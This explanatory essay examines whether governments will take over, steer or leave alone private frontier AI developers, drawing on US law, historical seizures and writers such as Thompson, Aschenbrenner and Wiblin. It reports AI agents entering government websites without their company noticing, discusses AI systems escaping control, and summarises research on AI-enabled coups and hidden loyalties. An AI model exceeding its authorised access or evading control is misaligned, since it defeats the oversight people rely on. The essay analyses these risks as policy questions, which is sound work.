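# Whether governments would let private companies build transformative AI, and what past reversals of technology policy show

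## What counts as a threat to state control, and what governments can do about it

Private companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most mental tasks. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. If the companies succeed, they would control transformative AI, which is AI able to change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, might follow.

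If a company were close to building a system that could rival the state, the government might let the work continue, take it over, or forbid it. Each view has defenders, who disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind.

### Coercion, dependence and escape

State control is a government's ability to enforce its decisions on everyone in its territory, including companies. A private AI project can weaken it in three ways that people often confuse.

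The company could coerce or defy the government. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics beneath two major encryption standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026). A company that found a working attack on a government's codes and kept it secret could read official messages or threaten to release them, and a court order would not make its staff forget how the attack worked.

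A government can become dependent on a company that has never disobeyed it. Armed forces have long relied on private arms makers, and this becomes evident when stocks run low. An analysis cited by CBS News in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (2026) found that the United States may have used more than half its inventory of four critical munitions in the war against Iran. Governments could become even more dependent on AI companies, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or switch it off overnight, while a missile already in a depot stays there even if its maker changes its mind. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who wants the state to seize the AI industry, believes this process has begun. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) describes AI as an enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State".

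The system could also escape everyone's control, including the company's. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, in mid-2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that the company had not noticed. This happened without any executive choosing to defy the government or any official coming to rely on the agents.

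These dangers call for different remedies. To guard against coercion, a government needs to be able to see what a company has and compel it to obey. To guard against dependence, it needs a second supplier or a copy of the model on its own machines. Neither remedy does much about a system that nobody controls, because officials who seize the company also acquire the unreliable system. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high if governments largely leave companies alone and low under a US national project, but they rate the risk of losing control as high in both scenarios. These ratings are the judgement of two authors who want a halt, but even a reader who thinks the risk of escape is small can accept that a change of owner does not make a system more reliable.

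The remedies can also work against each other. A defence ministry that buys from three developers protects itself from any one of them, but it also funds a race among them. Merging them into a single project would end the domestic race but leave the ministry with one supplier again.

### Why people expect the state to react

Much of the intuition that a government would never tolerate a private rival goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. He based the definition on means rather than aims because states have pursued all sorts of aims.

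By Weber's definition, a state must successfully claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. If a company owned an AI system that could defeat the police and the army, the government could still claim that monopoly, but the claim would no longer succeed, and there would no longer be a state. Officials who want to preserve the state therefore have a reason to act before a company has such a system, because afterward the company could resist them.

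Weber described what a state would lose, which gives it a reason to act. That isn't enough to predict that it will, because its officials might not notice the threat in time or agree on what they were seeing. Weber's definition also concerns physical force, so it applies directly to coercion but much less to dependence. It applies to an escaped system only if that system can use violence or stop the state from using it.

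Weber added a qualification that matters for AI: other institutions and individuals may use force "only to the extent to which the state permits it". A Weberian state can therefore contain private security guards and arms manufacturers. It could also contain an AI company with a dangerous model, provided that the company had the government's permission to hold the model and obeyed its orders. Weber's definition supports an expectation that states will insist on final authority over such models, but not necessarily on owning them. Demands for government ownership are weak evidence that it will happen. Adam Thierer points out in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for sweeping political control have come with every major technological revolution.

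### Private AI in late 2026

No company has shown that it could overpower a state today, but governments are now choosing their response with the companies' own warnings in front of them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capability. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, with no human input between rounds of improvement. Business Standard adds that some of the designs beat published ones by a factor of ten or more. On 30 November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Both steps reflect worry about recursive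 self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own. Some observers think this could arrive by the summer of 2027, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In *AI #195* (2026), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz allows that AI capable of overthrowing governments might come within a year, but says it also might not.

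### From leaving alone to prohibiting

The possible responses form a scale: leave alone, inspect, steer, restrict, take over, prohibit.

A government leaves a company alone when it imposes no binding duties beyond ordinary law. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 comes close to this. It recommends internal controls and entrusts audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen stresses that it provides for no public authority that could receive reports or punish anyone. Inspection begins when someone outside the company has the right to look inside it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In November 2026, California published proposals for independent monitors in AI laboratories. It also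 proposed emergency shutdowns, which go beyond inspection.

In steering, the government uses contracts, loans and orders to shape what the company builds and whom it serves first. In restriction, it limits who may see, buy or use the technology, or sets conditions on how the company may run it. The owners keep their shares in both cases, and writers who expect governments to stop there call this soft nationalisation. Nationalisation proper transfers a company or industry to government ownership. A takeover can also be narrower. For example, a government might move only the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory and leave the rest of the business where it was. Prohibition forbids the work itself. A complete prohibition would also bind the government's own laboratories, unlike a takeover that shuts out private firms so that the state can continue alone.

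Governments need not move up this scale one step at a time. Wasil and colleagues imagined a company that begins to lose control of an AI that has sped up its research tenfold. In their scenario, the government should, within 48 hours, halt development of that system, secure its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), and convene experts on AI and national security. After this temporary prohibition, they expected that Washington would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China over the following weeks to years. They justified the takeover on the grounds that private firms could neither protect the weights from theft nor resist the pressure to compete. That reasoning is sound for theft and domestic rivalry, but the national laboratory would still have to find out how to control the system, and they feared that a race with China might leave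 scientists too little time to do so.

Governments can also target other countries' projects, an option the scale does not cover. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development, and the threat alone may slow everyone down.

### What American law allows

A handful of legal powers determine which of these steps a US president could take quickly. China's government works under different laws and limits.

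For national defence, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). To use the power over contracts, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise obtain it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing capacity easily fits that description, but a finished model fits it less well because anyone who holds the weights can copy them.

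The Act's original Title II also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The surviving powers are also temporary, and most were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and the President signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A bill before the House would renew the Act for five years but limit priority orders to declared emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none, so support for the Act does not imply support for giving the government more power over companies.

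Export control law forbids giving listed technology to foreigners without a government licence. The "deemed export" rule extends this to transfers inside the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country. Even letting a colleague read the plans or talking them through can be a release, according to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national laboratory in California. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, are exempt, according to *Deemed Exports*, from the Commerce Department's export office, BIS. If the government listed a developer's model weights, the company would need licences before some of its foreign researchers could continue working with them, which could be a severe restriction for a company that employs many. The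 rule wouldn't stop an all-American team, so it is more useful to a government worried about leaks than to one worried about the system itself.

Seizure costs more because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure that by market value. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. For comparison, the administration was seeking a record $1.5 trillion for the whole Defense Department. Courts would not accept Ackerman's suggestion that the state give the owners "$20 and bus fare." Taking a copy of one model might cost far less than taking the company, though it is unclear how a court would price it.

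The remaining limit is on who may order a seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do this. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government admitted that it had not met the title's conditions. That title is no longer in force, and a president would need new authority from Congress for a general takeover of an AI company.

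*Youngstown* offers less protection in an emergency than this suggests, because the ruling came nearly eight weeks after Truman's order. Wasil and colleagues gave the government two days to halt a dangerous system. A president who acted that fast would have stopped the work, and perhaps copied the weights, long before the justices heard the case. American law makes it easy to steer and restrict AI companies but hard to own them for long against the will of Congress.

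### When governments change their minds

Laws like these show what a government may do now, but not whether it will keep to its choice. A state reverses policy when it abandons a settled rule or promise about a technology, in either direction. "Settled" excludes proposals that never took effect and temporary powers that expired, such as the requisition authority that Congress let lapse in 1953.

A government reverses ownership when it takes over a private technology or transfers a public one to private firms. The owners can usually go to court, and money can settle much of the dispute. A government reverses a restriction when it bans what it used to allow or allows what it used to ban. Lifting a ban is harder to undo than imposing one, because a government can reimpose a ban on selling a technology, but foreigners will keep what they learned while sales were allowed.

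A government may also go back on a promise to another state, for instance by leaving a treaty or resuming work it had agreed to stop. No court can force the government to keep its promise, and compensation would be little use to a country that had given up a weapon while its rival kept one. The other state has to judge the promise before relying on it, and much of the evidence it has is the government's record.

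## The view that governments will take over frontier AI

Some people expect governments to take control of frontier AI. They start from Max Weber's definition of the state as the body that claims a monopoly on legitimate force, and argue that AI will soon provide too much force for a state to leave it with a company. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument in March 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted the same outcome, with dates, almost two years earlier.

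### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson published "Anthropic and Alignment" just after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for insisting on two limits to military use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison held. His answer, the core of which Gruber (2026) quotes on the blog Daring Fireball, runs like this:

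1. Law rests on power. Thompson is thinking first of international law, which binds a state only as far as somebody can enforce it.
2. A few capabilities are so powerful that they limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI is on course to become such a capability, and nobody has argued this more loudly than Amodei.
4. A company that builds such AI and keeps the last word on its use is therefore building a power base that could rival the US military.
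5. The government will not tolerate that. Either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive.

Thompson offers this as a description of how states behave. He grants that today's models do not rival the military, so the conclusion depends on the third step coming true, and he gives no date for that. In the fifth step, the company obeys the government but remains privately owned. To conclude that governments will take over, the argument would also need to show that obedience requires ownership.

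The economics blogger Noah Smith sets a lower threshold for government control in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. A person with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US armed forces, but they could not stop him from destroying a city, which is reason enough to forbid private bombs. On this reasoning, a government need not wait until a company could beat its army. Smith expects states to try to seize control "in some way" once frontier AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. That phrase would cover strict licensing as well as nationalisation.

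### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. One reason he gave was that a start-up could not protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, and a stolen model would give China the results of years of American research. He also thought such an important weapon belonged under a military chain of command, overseen by Congress and the courts, rather than under a chief executive. He expected a close race with China and wanted the US to have a large enough lead to leave time for safety work.

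Aschenbrenner expected alarming demonstrations of AI to change the mood in Washington, and by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A government that had seemed inattentive would then move very fast, as governments did when Covid spread in early 2020. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture with the cloud providers, rather than have soldiers seize their laboratories. Congress would approve enormous sums for chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He allowed that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, so his forecast could come true without the government taking shares in the companies.

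As of December 2026, the deadline is still ahead. The early steps have gone roughly as he expected: the defence secretary has threatened a developer with the Defense Production Act, several senators have proposed that federal agencies study nationalisation, and the companies' own reports on cyber capability have alarmed officials. The later steps have not happened. The leading researchers still work for competing private firms, and the September accord left even audits to company boards. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so any future takeover would mean fighting or paying many more owners.

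The US government would have to change course sharply by the end of 2028 for Aschenbrenner to be right. His comparison with Covid explains how that could happen, but it also makes the forecast hard to test in the meantime, because years of inaction are consistent with a sudden change later.

### Objections from law and from conduct

Thompson's first step does not transfer well from foreign to domestic affairs. No court has authority over both the United States and North Korea, but when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, he returned them. Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, notes that the United States is still mostly governed by law, and he thought Anthropic had a good chance of winning in court.

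jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, has a reply. The author, a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that a government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers once the stakes are high enough. That is plausible if the president and Congress want the same thing. Gruber's complaint about the Anthropic affair was that Congress had been absent from it, and an absent Congress passes no new requisition powers.

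Wiblin's main objection is that Thompson moves from predicting what governments will do to approving of it. Even if a powerful government will predictably crush a company that sets it terms, that does not make the crushing acceptable or the company foolish to resist. Whether a takeover is likely and whether it would be justified are questions that need different evidence. A forecast of a takeover is no weaker if the takeover would be unjust, and a good case for public control is little evidence that officials will act on it.

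Thompson also makes a moral argument, which is that the president is elected and Amodei is not. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, goes further and argues that even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians would give executives a say in who counts as a civilian. Wiblin accepts that this could be a fair reason for the Pentagon to end a contract and buy elsewhere, but he doesn't think it justifies trying to ruin the supplier. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies that restrict military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is the only part of this exchange that bears on the forecast, because it suggests that a president who seized a company for setting such limits might face a political backlash.

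Wiblin also tests Thompson's explanation against what the government did. If officials had concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he reasons, they would have acted against the whole industry. They would have made rules against careless development and leaks to China, asked Congress for new powers, and tried to keep researchers on their side. He saw none of this in March 2026. The government had instead singled out Anthropic, the company that had done most to warn it of the danger, and had then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

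This is good evidence about the motive in one dispute, but much weaker evidence against the forecast. Thompson's mechanism starts when officials believe that AI threatens the state, and Wiblin shows only that they did not act as if they believed it that spring. He says he partly agrees that AI's power could justify intervention. His argument does mean that the Pentagon dispute can't be treated as a confirmed example of the theory.

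The third step has a separate weakness. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe the leading models as close to interchangeable, with free Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind. A company whose product others can match within months is unlikely to rival the state, since the government can buy from someone else. Smith would answer that several companies with overwhelming AI amount to several warlords, which is no better for the state than one. His reply works if the technology lets its owners overpower a government, but if it mainly gives them a better product, competition would limit their power much as a takeover would. Nobody yet knows how long a lead would last if AI began to speed up its own development, and that matters more here than the size of today's gaps.

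### Use without ownership

A government that wants AI for its army may need only the right to use it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, he said the Act would let him compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. If that supply is enough, the government needs only Thompson's first option, obedience, and the shareholders can keep their ownership of the company.

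The reply is that access to a model quickly loses value and leads to larger demands. jhallard describes the sequence in a thought experiment. The government first obtains an existing model with the contractual limits removed. Within a quarter, newer models have overtaken it, so the government demands the latest one. That model refuses some military requests because of its training, which no contract change can fix. The government then has to order the company to train a different model. At each stage, officials get what they asked for and discover that they need authority over an earlier part of the production process.

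The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reaches a similar conclusion from contract disputes over who decides what counts as lawful and safe use. It argues that such disputes make nationalisation plausible because the state is likely to harden its position once it can't do without the model.

This reply explains why a government might want control over training, but not why it would have to own the company. Under a contract, officials could write a model's specification, post inspectors in the building and keep a copy of the weights. Whether that is a takeover depends partly on the definition, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with Lockheed Martin suggests he would have counted it as one. A clearer test of whether a contractor is still a private company, in the sense that concerned Thompson, is whether it may refuse the government's next order. A company without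 that right has lost its independence even if the government owns none of its shares.

### Whether the staff would stay

jhallard doubts that a frontier developer would keep producing under government orders the way a steel mill does, because there is no reliable recipe for the next model and a few researchers hold much of the know-how. Many of them are already rich, joined for the mission, and can move to a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Money alone does not rebuild such a team. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, when jhallard wrote in early 2026, still had not regained a place among the leading American developers.

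In the thought experiment, the company starts to decline before anyone resigns, as people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, probably from the teams that study how to make models behave as intended, and each departure forces a reorganisation. Investors begin to account for political risk, and the company's valuation, which jhallard puts at about 25 times revenue, falls just as its enormous commitments to buy computing power come due. The government guarantees those commitments to prevent a wider crash. In exchange it gets board seats and more classified work, which slows research further and leaves the government in control of a company that has fallen behind. jhallard estimates that the American lead over China was about seven months, so even a short delay could use up much of it.

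The author says the scenario is invented. Its weakest part is where people would go, because it follows one company whose competitors can still hire. If the US government took over all the leading developers at once, researchers who resigned could go abroad, join a small firm or retire, and some researchers would stay. Others might volunteer. In Aschenbrenner's account, researchers move to their secure site during what they believe is a national emergency, not after a quarrel about contract terms.

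A more radical answer is that AI systems that can do AI research could replace the people who leave. jhallard's own description of the work gives this some support. Most day-to-day work at a frontier developer is software development, and better models already speed it up. If models came to do nearly all of it, a government that held the weights and the computers could continue most of the work without the people who left.

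That would weaken the objection considerably, but it creates two problems for the takeover view. First, if a government waits until researchers are dispensable, the company will already have its most powerful systems and, by Thompson's reasoning, be most able to resist. If the government moves earlier, it still needs the staff. Second, a replacement model trained to refuse certain military tasks might also refuse to help build a successor that performs them, and retraining it would take people who know how. So the threat of resignation protects companies for a while, but probably protects them least once AI can replace their researchers, which is the scenario that most worries the state.

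### People who want public ownership

The writers discussed so far mostly ask what governments will do. Others campaign for governments to take over frontier AI, for reasons that have less to do with military power.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of each company. To reach that level, a company would have to double its number of shares and give the new ones to the Treasury, so an investor who owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5. Whenever the company issued further shares, including shares for employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury.

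The tax would apply to any firm that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or AI services. AI services cover developing or selling models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The tax would apply to chip makers and cloud providers as well as frontier developers. Firms with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

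A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and name as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The directors the commission chose could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

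With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not force one through if the other owners stood together. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, similarly describes the role as stopping decisions that hurt the public and pushing for ones that help. Sanders argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the proceeds and be able to slow the technology down. His office put the fund at $7 trillion, based on June 2026 valuations. A 5 per cent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

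The bill does not require the companies to serve the armed forces, so it would not settle the dispute that prompted Thompson's essay. It also offers the existing owners no compensation, and they would probably argue in court that a tax that takes half a company amounts to a seizure of property. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, points out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need to issue new shares.

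The bill looks unlikely to pass. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no progress beyond the Senate Finance Committee as of August. The idea of a public stake has wider support than the bill, though. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has also proposed taking equity in AI companies, without saying how much or what the government would do with it. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, the administration's savings accounts. A small stake would make the government an investor without giving it control of the companies.

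Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, so they think the companies may never earn a lasting profit, even though people find the products useful. If investors did give up, they would have Congress turn the research side into something like national laboratories and run the computing side like a public utility. They would not give executives or investors generous exit terms, and they would put staff on civil service pay, which would make them even harder to keep.

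Under this plan, the state steps in because the companies are weak, which reverses Thompson's logic. The plan's condition is far from met at Anthropic's November valuation, but it could be met quickly in a crash. In jhallard's scenario, the government also gains control through a rescue. Public ownership could come about this way without any official believing in superintelligence.

Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without waiting or compensating their owners. He calls AI a question of sovereignty that the people must win, and his Forever Wars article *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* argues that only the state has enough power to match the companies. When a reader pointed out that France had paid heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s, Ackerman answered that the AI owners should get nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production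 Act, but that law no longer allows requisition. Confiscation would need a new statute, and the Fifth Amendment would still be an obstacle to taking the companies without compensation. His proposal is better read as an effort to widen what the American left will ask for than as a plan a president could carry out.

### The danger of a state without rivals

A takeover would concentrate in the government the capability that Thompson and Smith fear in a company's hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research group Forethought, examines this risk. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that do the same work could remove that check. The study warns of systems trained to obey one leader, hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having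 exclusive access to the strongest models. A president or a chief executive could exploit all of these, so the study also gives reason not to simply leave the companies alone.

Who owns frontier AI matters because it affects how many groups have access to it. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that several developers can check one another and give the rest of society more than one supplier. A single government project would remove that check and combine control of the technology with the state's existing powers. They are unsure whether merging the companies would better protect the model weights or ease the race with China, and they tentatively oppose it, mainly because it would concentrate power.

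Aschenbrenner answers that American institutions have restrained the military for more than two centuries, whereas a company's board can be replaced in a weekend. He has a point about boards, but courts and legislatures restrain a president partly because the people under him may refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace many of those people. A public project would need new safeguards, such as giving several independent bodies access to the models and training systems to refuse unlawful orders from anyone. A government that took over a company because the company's model refused an order would have reason to resist the second safeguard.

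Plans for public ownership differ a good deal in how much they would centralize control and how much outside scrutiny they would allow. The Sanders bill would leave the companies separate, bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, and require it to publish those votes every quarter. Aschenbrenner's single secure project would have far fewer outside observers, and the secrecy that protected it from Chinese spies would also hide it from most of Congress.

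## The view that AI companies will stay private

People who expect frontier AI to stay with private companies disagree about why. Some expect the government to get what it wants by steering the companies, and others expect it to leave them largely alone. A more pessimistic argument is that governments will eventually want to stop AI development but will no longer be able to.

### Steering without owning

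Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024, partly in answer to Aschenbrenner, that the US government would steer private AI companies. They wrote that private American companies led the field and would be among the first to build transformative AI, which would change warfare and the balance of power. Because the government had put military and technological superiority first for decades, they expected it to seek influence over the technology but not to slow its development unless China joined an agreement. They concluded that the government would tighten its control in steps as new security worries arose, and they saw the 2022 export controls on chips as an early step.

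They called this process soft nationalisation and listed thirteen sets of measures, most of them ranging from mild to severe. Officials might ask a company for regular data or station someone there permanently. They might advise its managers or appoint them, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A developer might have to report a large training run, obtain a licence for it, or abandon it. Other measures would limit a company's customers, the uses of its AI, and its computing power. Researchers might need security clearances, and the state could even conscript them. The government could also impose special taxes, take a stake in a company, or buy it outright.

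One reader objected that the milder measures shouldn't be called nationalisation, since most American industries face plenty of regulation and nobody calls them nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed. Their list runs from reporting rules to a full purchase, so it covers almost anything a government might do, which makes their forecast hard to refute. But they expect full nationalisation only as a last resort, so an early move to it would count against the forecast.

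They thought officials would fear that a takeover would end the competition behind America's lead. Nationalising the industry would also require a massive ideological shift. Google, Microsoft and Meta would be hard to take over because each was worth over $1 trillion and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. Above all, the government could meet its security needs more cheaply with the milder measures.

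Recent events have weakened the argument from ideology most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counts a dozen companies in which the Trump administration took, within about a year, direct stakes or "golden shares", which carry a veto over major decisions. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026) points out that the same politicians spent the Biden years calling Democrats socialists. The argument from size has grown stronger, since Anthropic alone was worth $1.3 trillion when it listed. The argument from cost holds whatever officials believe about markets, but only as long as the cheaper measures work.

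In one of the paper's own scenarios, an AI company does not stay private. In 2035 a biotech start-up finds that its AI for developing vaccines also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys the company, puts its staff on the public payroll and bans similar private research. But a start-up is cheap to buy, and the scenario doesn't show what would happen if a trillion-dollar company made the same discovery.

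Another reader thought the account treated AI as a normal technology. This reader argued that if the US government became very worried about superintelligence, it would find ways round the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalisation or something hard to tell apart from it. The authors replied that ownership is not the same as control, and that the government probably wants control only over matters such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access. They also expected officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers. In that time the government would try many of the milder measures, and whether it went further would depend on how well they worked.

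The distinction between ownership and control is sound, but applying it here assumes that officials can separate a model's dangerous uses from its ordinary ones. They often can't do this with a general-purpose system, because a model that is good at repairing a customer's software is also good at finding flaws in a government's. Anyone who gives the answer about timing concedes that full nationalisation may eventually come. If the three to five years began in 2024, they will end between 2027 and 2029, a period that includes Aschenbrenner's deadline.

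A recent case at the chip maker Nvidia shows how far a government can steer a company without owning it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after allegations of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. The board rejected his offer to return. President Trump then campaigned for him, Vice President JD Vance made the case to directors, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. According to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Trump said the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

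The directors also had a financial reason to give way. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 per cent that day, adding roughly $1 trillion to its value, according to Business Standard's *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go to keep AI*. Trump had at first recommended a successor, but pressed harder for Huang as markets fell. His intervention is good evidence that a president can direct a company he does not own, though Nvidia's importance to the stock market had also influenced him.

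Companies that dislike such pressure could try to move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could easily block a move with existing export controls, and probably would.

### Small public stakes

A government can also own part of a company and leave the rest in private hands. Citing the Financial Times, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a US public fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in autumn 2026. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and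 Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

How much control a government gets from a stake in a company depends more on the terms than on the size. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board. At U.S. Steel it holds a special stake, which Thierer says the government used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

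In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026), a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, thinks nationalisation begins with government stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls, and rarely with a seizure. By this definition, he says, it has already started. One of his examples is India, which may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. His definition is very broad, since it counts even a small non-voting stake.

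Kalash wants government stakes to stay passive. He would put them in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and cap or suspend their voting rights. The company would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in public contracts and no promise of rescue. He worries that a government will be slower to investigate a company it partly owns. Companies might want that, since giving up a small stake could cost them less than strict regulation or a break-up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, also suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If that is the motive, public stakes may help keep the companies private.

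In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its stock, subject to shareholders' approval, to a public benefit fund, which would share its wealth without giving the state any shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their* describes the fund as an entity within the company and notes that Anthropic had revealed little about whom the fund would support. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

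### The case for leaving companies alone

Thierer's essay of June 2026 rejects all of these arrangements, from outright ownership to small stakes. He would deal with problems through broad taxes and general rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock write that under his ideal of "permissionless innovation", the government would enforce existing laws and otherwise encourage voluntary standards.

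His main reason is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Competing firms find out by trying them, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He points to the internet, where companies were free to experiment and American ones came to lead the world. The comparison fits products built with AI better than frontier models. Almost anyone could start a website, but few companies can pay for a frontier training run, so a hands-off policy protects competition among only a handful of firms.

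Thierer also warns that companies would compete for officials' favour. He recalls the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter asked to sort out the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to do so. This is a strong example of how regulation can go wrong, but Huang's return suggests that a company can also win political favour without a regulator or a public shareholder, by becoming so large that a president worries about its share price.

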